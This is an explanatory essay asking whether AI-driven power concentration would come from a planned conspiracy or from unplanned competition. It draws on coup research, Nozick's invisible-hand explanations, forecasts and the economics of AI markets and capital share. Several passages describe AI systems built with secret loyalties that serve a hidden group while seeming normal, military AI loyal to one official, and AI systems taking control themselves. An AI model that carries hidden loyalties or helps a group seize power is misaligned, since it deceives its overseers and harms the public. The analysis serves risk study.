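# Would a small elite controlling advanced AI be a conspiracy or an unplanned result of self-interest?

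## What separates a plot from an unplanned outcome

Power is concentrated when a few people make the most important decisions and no one else can effectively check them. Power here means the ability to decide what happens, even when the people affected object. Every society distributes that ability unequally. Some researchers worry that artificial intelligence could make the distribution far more unequal, because whoever directs AI systems that do most of the work in firms, ministries and armies might need very little from anyone else. They disagree about how such an elite would form. Its members might carry out a plan they had agreed on, or it might emerge from a struggle among rivals, or it might form while everyone involved was going about ordinary business.

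The world is some way from that state today. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Yet over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the feared change as an AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI systems. That description does not depend on what anyone intended, so the same end state could come about in very different ways.

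### One outcome, three histories

Suppose that in 2040 five people make all the important decisions in a large democracy and, through it, in much of the world. Two of them run AI companies, one controls the supply of advanced chips, one heads the defence ministry and one advises the president. Together they decide which AI systems the country builds, who may use the strongest ones, where the money goes and whether there will be a war. The country still holds elections. Hadshar describes a similar scenario in an interview with 80,000 Hours, in which biased AI systems help the parties pick their candidates, the candidate with the best handouts wins, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

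How did the five get there?

Perhaps they met in 2030 and agreed to take control. The company heads built secret loyalties into the AI systems they sold to the state, so the systems served the five while seeming to behave normally. The defence official made sure nobody tested the systems too hard. Ten years later the five divided up the decisions as they had agreed. In that case they are a coordinated group, meaning people who have agreed on a plan to gain or keep power. A coordinated group that acts in secret is called a cabal.

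Or perhaps they never met. Each wanted to be the one at the top and spent the decade buying up competitors, courting generals and turning the public against the other four. They also acted partly out of fear. Hadshar's article warns of a "scramble for power", in which people who think everyone else is consolidating power try to seize it first. Dozens of contenders fell away until five remained, none strong enough to remove the rest. This is uncoordinated ambition, in which several actors each deliberately seek power with no agreement among them.

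A small elite could also form without any of its members wanting to rule. In one scenario, firms replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, investors back the companies with the best models, voters back whoever promises them a bigger share of the proceeds, and ministries sign contracts with the only suppliers whose systems are good enough. By 2040, only five people's choices still make much difference, although all five have only been doing their jobs. This is by-product concentration, in which many people's ordinary choices concentrate power without anyone aiming for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a smaller version, in which people delegate more and more decisions to tools from the top two AI companies and the owners' influence grows as a result.

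These histories differ in whether anyone sought this power and whether the people who sought it agreed with one another. The familiar choice between conspiracy and accident treats these two questions as one. The rivals who never met sought power deliberately but agreed on nothing, so "deliberate" does not imply "coordinated". An outcome is emergent when it arises from the interaction of many separate choices without an agreed plan. This includes uncoordinated ambition as well as concentration of power as a by-product. Proving that there was no cabal therefore does not prove that nobody was after power. An email in which one executive dreams of running the country is evidence of ambition, but is not enough to show a plot.

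The three histories leave out a case in which people coordinate closely on something other than power. In an invented scenario from Hadshar's article, the United States government, afraid that China will overtake it, puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and company executives. The leading company, Apex, secures three of the nine seats. A few years later the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and controls most of the tax base. Its founders planned to stay ahead of China, and they would not count as a coordinated group for that alone. But the council's AI systems later begin quietly to favour Apex, and its executives use them to entrench their influence, which shows how one history can turn into another without any obvious break.

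### Hadshar's grid

Hadshar has also mapped a wider range of outcomes, including the possibility that AI systems themselves end up in charge. One axis of her grid covers who holds the concentrated power, from humans to AIs, and the other covers how power concentrates, from power-seeking to emergence.

| | By power-seeking | Emergently |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans end up with power** | A small group uses AI to seize control | Economic and social change strips most people of influence and leaves a few with nearly all of it |
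| **AIs end up with power** | AI systems pursuing goals of their own take control | Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose their influence over institutions bit by bit |

"Emergently" has a narrower sense on this grid than the one given above. Hadshar's axis separates cases by whether anyone was seeking power, so five rivals who each wanted to rule would fall on the power-seeking side, even though none of them planned the resulting arrangement.

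Hadshar treats both axes, human versus AI and power-seeking versus emergent, as spectra. If an executive approves whatever an AI adviser drafts, using information that another AI system selected, it is hard to say whether a human or a machine is deciding. Motives can also be mixed, since a founder may enter a race for the profits and stay in it for the influence. Hadshar expects most scenarios to contain a mix on each axis and sees little use in drawing exact lines. She also doesn't assume that human concentration is better than AI concentration, or that an emergent version is less bad than a power-seeking one, and asks people who hold such preferences to argue for them. This approach seems right for anyone sorting possible futures, but a court trying a conspiracy case has to decide whether there was an agreement.

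In the bottom row, power could shift without concentrating if many AI systems held it and no human did. The question about a small human elite belongs to the top row, but the two rows are not sharply separated, so AI systems will probably play some part in any answer.

The speed of a change is poor evidence about whether anyone planned it. Power-seeking can be sudden, as in a coup, but a head of state can also deliberately dismantle a democracy over many years, one court appointment and one election rule at a time. Emergence can take decades, as economic change does, but it can also be fast. Hadshar imagines companies racing to deploy extremely persuasive AI until most people can no longer judge what is going on, which could quickly strip the public of its influence without anyone having set out to do so.

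### Invisible hands and hidden hands

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) draws a distinction closely related to the one between a plot and an unplanned outcome. An invisible-hand explanation, named after Adam Smith's phrase, shows that something that looks designed came about without anyone intending it. The opposite is a hidden-hand explanation, which shows that some person or group designed what looks like a disconnected set of facts.

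A price is an everyday product of the invisible hand. Liberty Fund's *Invisible Hand Explanations of Society* observes that no one enters an exchange in order to produce a price, yet a price results. A surprise party is the work of a hidden hand. A friend cancels dinner, a sister asks when you will be home, and the neighbour borrows some chairs. These seem like unrelated, slightly irritating events until you walk into the party and learn that they were planned together.

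One of Nozick's examples is a housing model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which people want, say, 55 percent of their neighbours to belong to their own group, and move house to get it. The result can be extreme segregation that none of them wanted. If control of advanced AI became concentrated as an unplanned result of self-interest, it would have to happen in much the same way, through mild preferences adding up to a drastic pattern.

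Nozick described two mechanisms. In an equilibrium process, each actor adjusts to local conditions, which changes the conditions for nearby actors, and these adjustments together form the pattern. In a filtering process, something eliminates whatever does not fit the pattern. Suppose that AI companies whose leaders refuse to race lose their investors and close. Every surviving leader is then a racer, and each has a biography that explains why. By Nozick's reasoning, the filter, rather than the collected biographies, explains why *all* the survivors race. Social scientists would call this a structural explanation because it attributes the outcome to people's positions and incentives, so replacing the individuals would change little.

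Both of Nozick's definitions depend on how an outcome first appears, so they do not exactly match the three histories. A hidden-hand explanation fits if the five agreed on a plan and carried it out behind a show of normal competition. If they look like a cabal but gained their position through a million purchases and votes, the explanation is an invisible-hand one. Neither kind fits a group that announced its plan and then carried it out.

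The rivals are harder to classify, but a debate about science helps. *Invisible Hands and the Success of Science* (Wray, 2000) examines the philosopher David Hull's claim that science succeeds largely because scientists seek credit and produce knowledge along the way. Wray finds in Hull what he calls the independence requirement, which holds that an invisible-hand explanation is useful only if the individuals' goals could differ from the overall result. If scientists simply wanted knowledge and got it, their success would need no such explanation. The rivals are a mixed case by that test. Each wanted supreme power, so it is not surprising that power ended up in very few hands, but none of them wanted to share it five ways. Wray argues that scientists deliberately designed many of their institutions to produce knowledge, and he adds a hidden-hand explanation to Hull's account while narrowing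 the scope of the invisible hand.

What creates an elite can also differ from what keeps it in place. Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, remarks that hidden-hand explanations tend toward theories of a ruling class or, more extremely, of a conspiracy. He adds that a ruling class might itself arise through an invisible-hand process, "even if later it consciously maintains itself". Nozick also insists that the term "invisible hand" is descriptive. Applying it to a process does not imply approval, and many undesigned patterns are bad.

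People's tastes influence which of these explanations they accept. Nozick took the popularity of conspiracy theories as evidence that some people find hidden plots satisfying as explanations, a taste the philosopher Karl Popper had already criticised. Nozick himself found "a certain lovely quality" in invisible-hand explanations, in which no one plans the outcome. Either taste can mislead, since an explanation based on market forces can be elegant but wrong about a particular case.

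### Why AI might concentrate power at all

The dispute about plots and accidents matters only if AI substantially changes the distribution of power. Hadshar's article gives three reasons to think it might.

People have leverage when they can make the powerful take account of them by withholding something, such as their work. AI could remove that leverage by replacing human labour. Around half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, currently pays for human labour. If AI does the same tasks better and more cheaply, much of that money may go to the owners of AI systems, and a strike by people whose work no one needs would put no pressure on the powerful.

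AI could also let a few people do what once took many. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Anyone who depends on that many people has to persuade them that the project is at least tolerable. A leader with an AI workforce could run a company or stage a coup without having to persuade them.

Finally, if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the first company to reach that point might pull far ahead before its competitors can respond. Each generation of AI could speed up the next, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects significant gaps between developers even without a massive explosion.

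None of these reasons implies a particular motive. A coordinated group could use a big technical lead against others, ambitious rivals could compete for one, and a company that only wanted to sell software might gain one without realizing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists military power grabs and economic concentration as separate mechanisms, and holds that in the extreme almost all global power could end up with one country, company or person. A power grab is a deliberate seizure of control over an institution by means its rules do not allow. Even a successful one would leave those behind it far from holding almost all global power, since, as Hadshar's article notes, not even the most powerful government in the world makes all the important decisions today.

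Power may also stay dispersed, and Hadshar's article gives several reasons why. AI might turn out to be only modestly better than people at important skills such as persuasion. The feedback loop in AI research might be weak, in which case developers who fall behind would catch up. Competition might keep strong models available to ordinary customers. Electorates, courts and the press, along with most people who are powerful now, stand to lose from extreme concentration and will resist it if they can see it coming. Distrust of the technology might also help, since a would-be ruler who suspects that an AI army could turn on its master has a good reason not to build one. Hadshar still considers extreme concentration likely enough to be "very concerning", though far from guaranteed.

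*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a concentration of power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The explanation would differ across the three histories. A cabal would set out to disable courts, elections and a free press, while ambitious rivals would each attack whichever of these stood in their way. In by-product concentration, those institutions might survive intact but no longer decide anything important.

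## The view that a small group would plan to take control

In the first of the three histories, five people agreed in 2030 to take control, and by 2040 they had it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that Forethought published in April 2025, makes a detailed case that something like this could happen. Advanced AI, they argue, could let a very small group, or even a single person, seize a state illegally, and established democracies would be at risk too. The argument doesn't require anyone to be plotting now. Many people have wanted to rule, and most failed because others would not give them the help they needed. The three worry about what such people could do once AI supplied that help.

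### The people who can refuse

Taking over a state has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to occupy the capital, police have to keep crowds off the streets, and officials have to go on collecting taxes and paying salaries for the new rulers. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. David Hume observed in the 1740s that even tyrants depend on such support. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but his power to lead his own guards depended on their opinion of him.

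In August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials, including the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced that they had taken charge of the country. They had agreed on a plan and formally commanded nearly all of the country's armed forces. But the commanders of elite units would not storm the Russian parliament building, where the opposition had gathered, and the attempt collapsed within three days. The plan failed because it depended on subordinates who could refuse orders. If machines had done the soldiers' work and obeyed whoever ran the defence ministry, the commanders' reluctance might not have mattered.

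Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always depended on the cooperation of the many people who carry out the state's use of force, and that autonomous systems may soon let a state use force at home and abroad without cooperative soldiers or police. Ball works at OpenAI on how free societies should adapt to AI, but he wrote the piece in a personal capacity. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* adds that an official who wanted to be rid of workers and soldiers could deliberately speed up their replacement.

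*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways in which AI could make other people's consent unnecessary.

People already in office could replace their staff and troops with AI systems loyal to them personally. Human soldiers may refuse orders they believe are illegal, but an AI system has whatever loyalties its training gave it. 80,000 Hours warns that a military might train its systems to follow a particular official rather than the law. Careful design does not entirely solve this problem, because an army has to take orders from someone. Astral Codex Ten notes that if that person is the president, the president can stage a coup at any time.

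People who build AI could also give it secret loyalties, as the five did in the first history. If AI systems help build their successors, a secret loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, until systems that have it are working in the ministries and the army. Company leaders are the most obvious people to attempt this, but 80,000 Hours also lists foreign adversaries and factions within a government.

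Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons development or breaking into computers. They could use it to gain power step by step until they could stage a coup, or to disable the forces that would oppose one. In the extreme case, their advantage would be large enough to overpower a country outright, a possibility that 80,000 Hours calls "even more sci-fi".

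These routes differ in how much planning they need. A secret loyalty to a named person is hard to explain unless somebody intended it, so finding one would be strong evidence of a plan. Personal loyalty is more ambiguous, because a president might order obedient systems out of fear of leaks or mutiny and notice only later that nobody was left who could refuse him. A technical lead is more ambiguous still, since every company in the race is trying to get one.

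*AI-Enabled Coups* gives much stronger support to the claim that somebody might deliberately take control than to the claim that a group would agree to do it. Conspirators recruit each other because each needs the others' troops, money or signatures. If AI can supply those things, a plotter needs fewer accomplices and, in the extreme case, none. A lone ruler with an AI workforce can plan without anybody's agreement and doesn't have to worry about accomplices who might leak or betray him. An alliance makes sense only while two people each control something the other cannot replace, such as a head of government with legal authority over the army and a company head with the AI systems.

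### Why small forces can win

Plotters often don't need to outgun everyone else, for reasons unrelated to AI. Daniel Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about the report in episode 46 of his podcast AXRP, and they began by discussing how coups work without AI.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), an influential account of coups, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on long interviews with participants. He argues that a coup works more like a coordination game than like a battle, which the stronger force wins, or an election inside the army, which the more popular side wins. In a coordination game, each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting other soldiers, and nobody wants to be on the losing side, so each officer backs the side he expects to win, which is the side he expects the other officers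 to back.

A small calculation shows how little an officer's political loyalty may count for. Suppose he suffers a loss L if he ends up on the losing side, whichever side that is, and gains a benefit v from standing by a government he prefers. He thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. Joining it then costs him (1 − p)L on average, while staying loyal costs him pL − v. He does better by joining when

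p > 1/2 + v/(2L).

An officer who cares ten times as much about avoiding prison or a firing squad as about his politics will join plotters he dislikes if he thinks their chance of success is above 55%. An officer who likes them just as strongly will still hold back if he puts their chance at 40%. These expectations are also self-fulfilling, because if every officer puts the chance at 60%, they all join and the coup succeeds.

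This is why a handful of troops can sometimes take a country. In Ghana in April 1967, a few junior officers with around 120 men came close to bringing down the military government. According to 80,000 Hours, a few battalions have succeeded in several cases because they persuaded other forces not to intervene. The Soviet committee of 1991 was less convincing. At its televised press conference, the vice-president's hands visibly shook, which gave officers who were deciding whom to obey a reason to doubt that the committee would prevail.

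AI changes this game in two ways. Very persuasive systems could directly influence what officers expect, and machines with a fixed loyalty would fight for their side regardless of who was winning. If such machines made up a tenth of an army and were certain to fight for the president, they could not defeat the other nine-tenths. But every officer would know which side the machines were on, and know that every other officer knew it too. That may be enough to bring the rest over to the president's side, in which case a plotter would need far less than a fully automated army.

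By the same reasoning, automation can also help the defenders. If the machines were certain to refuse an unlawful order, loyal officers would have reason to expect the coup to fail, and so to oppose it. On Singh's account, automation favours whichever side the machines are known to be on, which is not necessarily the plotters' side.

### One forecaster's numbers

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a blog post, estimates the probability of each of the main ways a very small group could take control of humanity's future. Its overall estimate is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that someone has solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

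Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The table uses the distinctions between the three histories to sort the routes by whether they need an agreement.

| Route | Estimate | One person's plan, an alliance, or neither |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | One of the two largest routes | Largely neither: the ruler already holds power at home, and a race between states delivers the rest |
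| A democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company | The other of the two largest routes | An alliance |
| An AI company leader gets past the company's own government | About 8% for all such routes together | One person's plan, if the leader acts alone |
| All routes | About 23% | A mixture |

The 8% seems to cover company leaders acting without their government's help, since nonplus says the figure is low because a company has to get past a government that can see it growing too powerful and can stop it. If so, company leaders acting against the state account for roughly a third of the total risk.

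These categories overlap. The first route belongs with one person's plan if the autocrat is trying to dominate the world, but he may only want his country to stay ahead. A company leader may have fellow plotters on the board. A president and an AI company can work closely together for years without planning to keep power, as the officials and executives on Hadshar's fictional council did at first.

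So the 23% is not an estimate of the chance of a conspiracy. Of the two largest routes, one clearly requires an agreement to take power, but the other can happen without one, and a company leader with secretly loyal AI systems might need no human partner. Someone could accept every number in the post and still think the elite is unlikely to form through a conspiracy.

The estimates are also uncertain, as nonplus acknowledges. The ranges are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose a contradiction, but it adds no new evidence, and small differences in the parts can compound. For example, multiplying the probabilities of five steps gives about 17% if each step has a 70% chance and about 3% if each has a 50% chance. Few people could confidently choose between 70% and 50% for an event that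 has never happened.

The estimate depends on the assumption that superintelligence and solved alignment both come about. A reader who gives that a 50% chance should count only about 12 percentage points of risk from this source, plus whatever risk remains if they don't both happen. Assuming solved alignment also removes something that might deter plotters, the fear that an AI army could turn on them.

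### What stands in the way

There is some historical support for the claim that a government could stop an over-powerful company. *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian report of Gautam Mukunda's column for Bloomberg, gives the example of the British East India Company, which minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000 men. That army was roughly twice the size of Britain's own, and its soldiers swore loyalty to the company rather than to the Crown. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of MPs held the company's shares or took its money. Britain still nationalised the company after the Indian uprising of 1857 and took over its territory and troops.

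Governments can take some comfort from the end of the East India Company's rule, but it took a rebellion to end it, and by then the company had ruled and plundered much of India for more than a century. A large part of Parliament had a financial interest in leaving it alone. The company never tried to overthrow the state that had chartered it, and the Bengalis who suffered under its taxes had no vote in London. The case therefore supports nonplus's low figure for a company leader who takes on the home government, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens to people whom no powerful government cares to protect.

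The best argument that a company leader could get past the government is that the company could hide secret loyalties in the AI systems the government buys. The government would discover these loyalties only if its testers could find them. 80,000 Hours thinks detection would be especially hard if one company were far ahead and few outsiders had access to its systems. This plan seems much less likely to work if several developers remain at a similar level, because rivals could examine one another's systems with tools about as good as those used to build them.

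A government strong enough to stop a company is also strong enough to take control itself. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, telling CBS that one government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could". He would prefer some form of joint oversight by several democratically elected governments. Amodei has an interest in saying this, since it is a reason not to hand his company to Washington. His claim also fits nonplus's estimates, in which heads of government account for most of the risk. If a president allied with a developer, the person who should have stopped the company would be its partner, and stopping them would fall to courts, legislators, officers and rival firms, none of whom commands the army.

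Armies are another obstacle, because they may be slow to hand weapons to autonomous systems. 80,000 Hours hopes that they will be cautious and insist on safeguards. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) argues that hard power is much more difficult to seize than many people in AI safety suppose. He is writing about rogue AI that overthrows governments by force, so his doubts apply only partly to human plotters. A rogue system would have to obtain weapons that nobody meant to give it, whereas a president already has the authority to order them, and his instructions could pass for ordinary ones for a while. Steckler's doubts apply more strongly to a company leader, who has no such authority.

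The usual argument against relying on military caution is that rivalry between great powers could overwhelm it, since a general who fears that the enemy is automating will not wait for a perfect test. In the coordination game, a plotter may also need only enough loyal machines to convince the remaining soldiers that resistance is hopeless. Both arguments have force, but delay would still hurt some plotters badly. If the armed forces take fifteen years to adopt systems that can act without human consent, most elected presidents will leave office before the option exists. An autocrat, or a founder who controls his company for life, can wait longer. They can also let the early stages happen unplanned, and act only after years of drift have brought them much of the way to control.

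Mature democracies almost never have coups, as 80,000 Hours itself points out, so predicting a coup in one has little precedent. Democracies do sometimes slide into dictatorship gradually, but that is rare too.

Defenders of the view reply that every case in the historical record involved plotters who needed other people's cooperation. If that need is what kept democracies safe, AI would remove the protection. This is a fair point, but it could be used to dismiss any historical evidence unless someone can say when it stops applying. Mature democracies may also be safe because they are rich, because their courts work, or because hardly anyone who rises to high office in them would consider a coup. Automating an army would not remove those protections, at least at first. How far the record still applies therefore depends on how much of a country's force can act without the agreement of a person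 who is free to refuse, which an outsider could partly check. The record is good evidence where almost none of it can, but it contains no precedent for a country whose forces automatically obey one office.

Even then, a low yearly risk might add up over time. Astral Codex Ten argues that the defenders of freedom would have to win every time, because a would-be dictator would have to win only once. With a constant risk of one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one successful coup is about 10% over a century and about 63% over a thousand years. This argument holds only if a successful dictator can never lose power again. Past dictators have died, quarrelled with their successors or lost their armies, and most dictatorships did not last. Astral Codex Ten expects sufficiently advanced technology to change that by letting a ruler control the population's minds permanently. That is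 a much larger assumption than the one needed for the coup itself, that soldiers would no longer have to agree to it.

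## The view that market competition would concentrate wealth without a plan

Economists and physicists have described several processes that could help bring about the third history, in which nobody wanted to rule. They mostly concern wealth rather than power, although rich people can often buy political influence. Some would leave a handful of people with nearly everything, while others would mainly enrich the millions who already own a lot of shares.

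### Why there may be room for only a few developers

A leading AI model is expensive to create but cheap to run. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. A year later, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), which was probably close to what it cost the company to run the model.

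Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $10 a year. A developer with ten million customers spends $110 on each in the first year. With a hundred million customers the figure is $20, and with a billion it is $11. The biggest developer can charge a price at which smaller ones lose money. The same model can also check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its owner can spread the cost of training over many industries.

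If all customers together pay M more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend F to keep up with the best models, at most M/F developers can break even. If M is $10 billion and F is $1 billion, the limit is ten. Spending on computing power for the leading systems has roughly tripled every year over 15 years. If F grows at that rate while M doubles every year, M is $80 billion and F is $27 billion after three years, so only two developers can break even. After five years, only one can. But if M triples every year and F only doubles, the limit after three years is 33. Korinek and Vipra see "a growing force towards natural monopoly" in the rising cost of training, but they say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

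One would expect AI prices to fall whether the market will stay competitive or soon be dominated by a few companies. In late 2024 the best models were so alike that users preferred OpenAI's to Google's only about 55% of the time. When rivals sell nearly the same product, they undercut each other until the price barely covers running costs, and none of them earns back the cost of training. Investors accept these losses because they hope to own a company that survives. Korinek and Vipra compare this to the early 2000s, when digital platforms competed fiercely and lost money for years until most of them failed and the few left began to earn monopoly profits.

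An intelligence explosion could also leave one developer far ahead. So far, though, the number of strong developers has grown. In 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead, the first version of Korinek and Vipra's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* predicted a highly concentrated market with few players. About a year later, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and few of them kept that position for more than a few months.

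*The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only four months behind the best closed ones. But ownership of the computing power that developers need is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power.

| What is measured | Figure | Period | Source |
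|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of the market for graphics chips (GPUs) | 90% | 2023 | OECD |
| Share of the cloud market held by the three largest providers | 74% | 2023 | OECD |
| Share of AI computing power owned by five US firms | 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending by the five largest US technology firms | $400 billion, with $660 billion forecast for 2026 | 2025 | OECD |
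| Developers offering the best quality at some price | 8 | April 2026 | OECD |
| Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months, slightly more than in October 2025 | Since January 2026 | Epoch AI |

The chip and cloud figures are old, and another Epoch AI summary puts the five firms' share of computing power at about two-thirds rather than 71%. According to the same summary, OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these firms for computing power. But Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so owning 71% of it does not mean controlling 71% of frontier development.

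The OECD admits that market shares for the models themselves are hard to find. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft had 30% with products built on OpenAI's models, and Google DeepMind had 7%. Anthropic was too small to have its own entry. Less than a year later it ranked fourth in the world by model quality, which suggests that shares from 2023 are a poor guide to 2026.

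### Why developers keep building

If the race is so expensive, the developers might all be better off if they all slowed down. A table with invented numbers shows why they may not slow down. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B slows down | B keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A keeps building** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B slows down, A gets 8 by building and 6 by slowing down. If B builds, A gets 4 by building and 2 by slowing down. A does better by building in either case, and so does B. So both build and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. They reach this result without any agreement, and replacing either chief executive would not change it if the new one faced the same payoffs.

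The 8 represents the reward for being the only one ahead. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) says the leading companies expect whoever builds the most capable general model to capture most of the market. Quirke works at Martian, a company with an interest in the alternative of sending each question to whichever of many models suits it best.

Fear of falling behind can keep developers racing even if they don't want to dominate. Suppose that A would rather slow down together than get ahead alone, so that being ahead is worth 5 instead of 8. With the other numbers unchanged, A will now slow down if it is more than 67% sure that B will too. If falling behind means living under B's dominance, which A values at −10 instead of 2, A must be more than 93% sure. Few companies know that much about a competitor's plans, so a developer that only wants to avoid being dominated may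 act the same way as one seeking dominance.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class the concentration of power as a systemic risk, one that no single actor intends, and treat racing as worsening every kind of AI risk. But while a race lasts, customers get several good models at low prices, so wealth does not concentrate straight away. The race concentrates the industry by raising the cost of keeping up, F, until some developers can no longer pay it.

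The table leaves out repeated dealings, outside inspection and penalties, any of which could change the numbers. If a government fined a developer 3 for building, slowing down would become the better choice whatever the rival did.

### How income could move from workers to owners

Even if the AI industry stayed competitive, AI could change how income is divided between workers and owners. Roughly 60% of income in rich economies goes to workers as wages. The rest, called capital's share, goes to people who own companies, machines, land and buildings.

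The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In their view, whether inequality keeps growing depends on whether machines need workers. When the rich accumulated hammers, they needed people to swing them, so each additional hammer earned less and the workers became more valuable. Accumulation therefore raised wages and held inequality in check.

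Trammell and Patel compare this with a desert in which a small group owns every oasis. If the owners dig so many wells that the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so much that they earn less in total. Robots that can do everything workers do would be different, because each new robot could run without a worker to operate it.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily firms switch between workers and machines when their relative cost changes. In a standard model, if K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour,

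capital income / labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where c is a constant. Suppose capital starts with 40% of income. If σ is 0.5, doubling the capital stock cuts capital's share to 25%. If σ is 2, doubling it raises the share to about 49%, and multiplying it by a hundred raises it to about 87%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports a low σ for the US economy in the past. They expect advanced AI to raise it until capital's share approaches 100%.

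That income would go to far fewer people than wages do. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public shares that households held. The next 9% owned 39%, and the poorest half owned 1%. Homes are more widely owned, but Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is a worse way to profit from automation than almost any other asset, because it isn't used to make computers, robots or energy.

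Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) accepts that capital's share could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. Unless machines can perfectly replace people at everything, that would require capital to keep accumulating forever. People save only if they earn enough to make waiting worthwhile and to replace equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. However much capital already exists, a new unit would have to return more than

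depreciation + the reward that savers demand for waiting.

Rapid progress raises the return that capital must earn for accumulation to continue, because next year's chips make this year's less valuable. If capital depreciates by 30% a year and savers want a 3% return after depreciation, the gross return must stay above 33% permanently. Otherwise accumulation eventually stops, perhaps when capital's share of income is 70% or 80%.

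This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share will vanish, and workers would be much better off with 30% of income than with none. It is a weaker answer to the worry about concentration. Suppose, for simplicity, that people owned all capital in the same proportions as American households own public shares. The top 1% would then receive about 16% of total income through their capital if capital's share of income were 30%, and about 38% if it were 70%.

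People may also keep paying for work done by humans. In June 2026 Patel interviewed Trammell together with Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. Imas argued that customers value human involvement in some services for its own sake, such as a doctor who delivers a diagnosis and offers support, even if AI does the rest of the work. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print by a person than for a unique one by AI. Their offers for the human print were far lower when there were 500 copies, but their offers for the AI print didn't change. If people mostly want a connection with one particular person, this kind of work cannot be mass-produced, and automation could make it a larger part of the economy.

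Trammell answered that a Mongolian economist centuries ago might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they could want, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented more things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects AI to lead to new automated goods too, though he says it could go either way. The history of computing gives both forecasts some support. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, because people ran out of valuable uses faster than chips got cheaper. But Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, because better models have created new uses for it. Imas stressed that nobody has collected good data on what people would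 pay for a human to do the work, so neither forecast has much evidence.

### How a faster-growing fortune takes over

If owners receive most of the income, differences among them start to matter more. Imagine a firm that produces 1% of all output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. The ratio between them starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The firm reaches half of all output when

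(1.30/1.03)^t = 99,

which takes about 20 years. After ten years it still has only 9%, so the public might not see much cause for alarm, but after thirty it has 92%.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumption is extreme. The firm would have to multiply its output by 190 in two decades without its growth slowing, starting from a size no company has reached. Large firms normally grow more slowly as they run short of customers, skilled staff or good ideas. A firm that sells to the rest of the economy also cannot earn more than the rest of the economy can pay. It could exceed that limit only if most of its output went into its own expansion, with robots building more robots. Full automation, as Trammell and Patel envisage it, would make that possible, though a government could still break the firm up.

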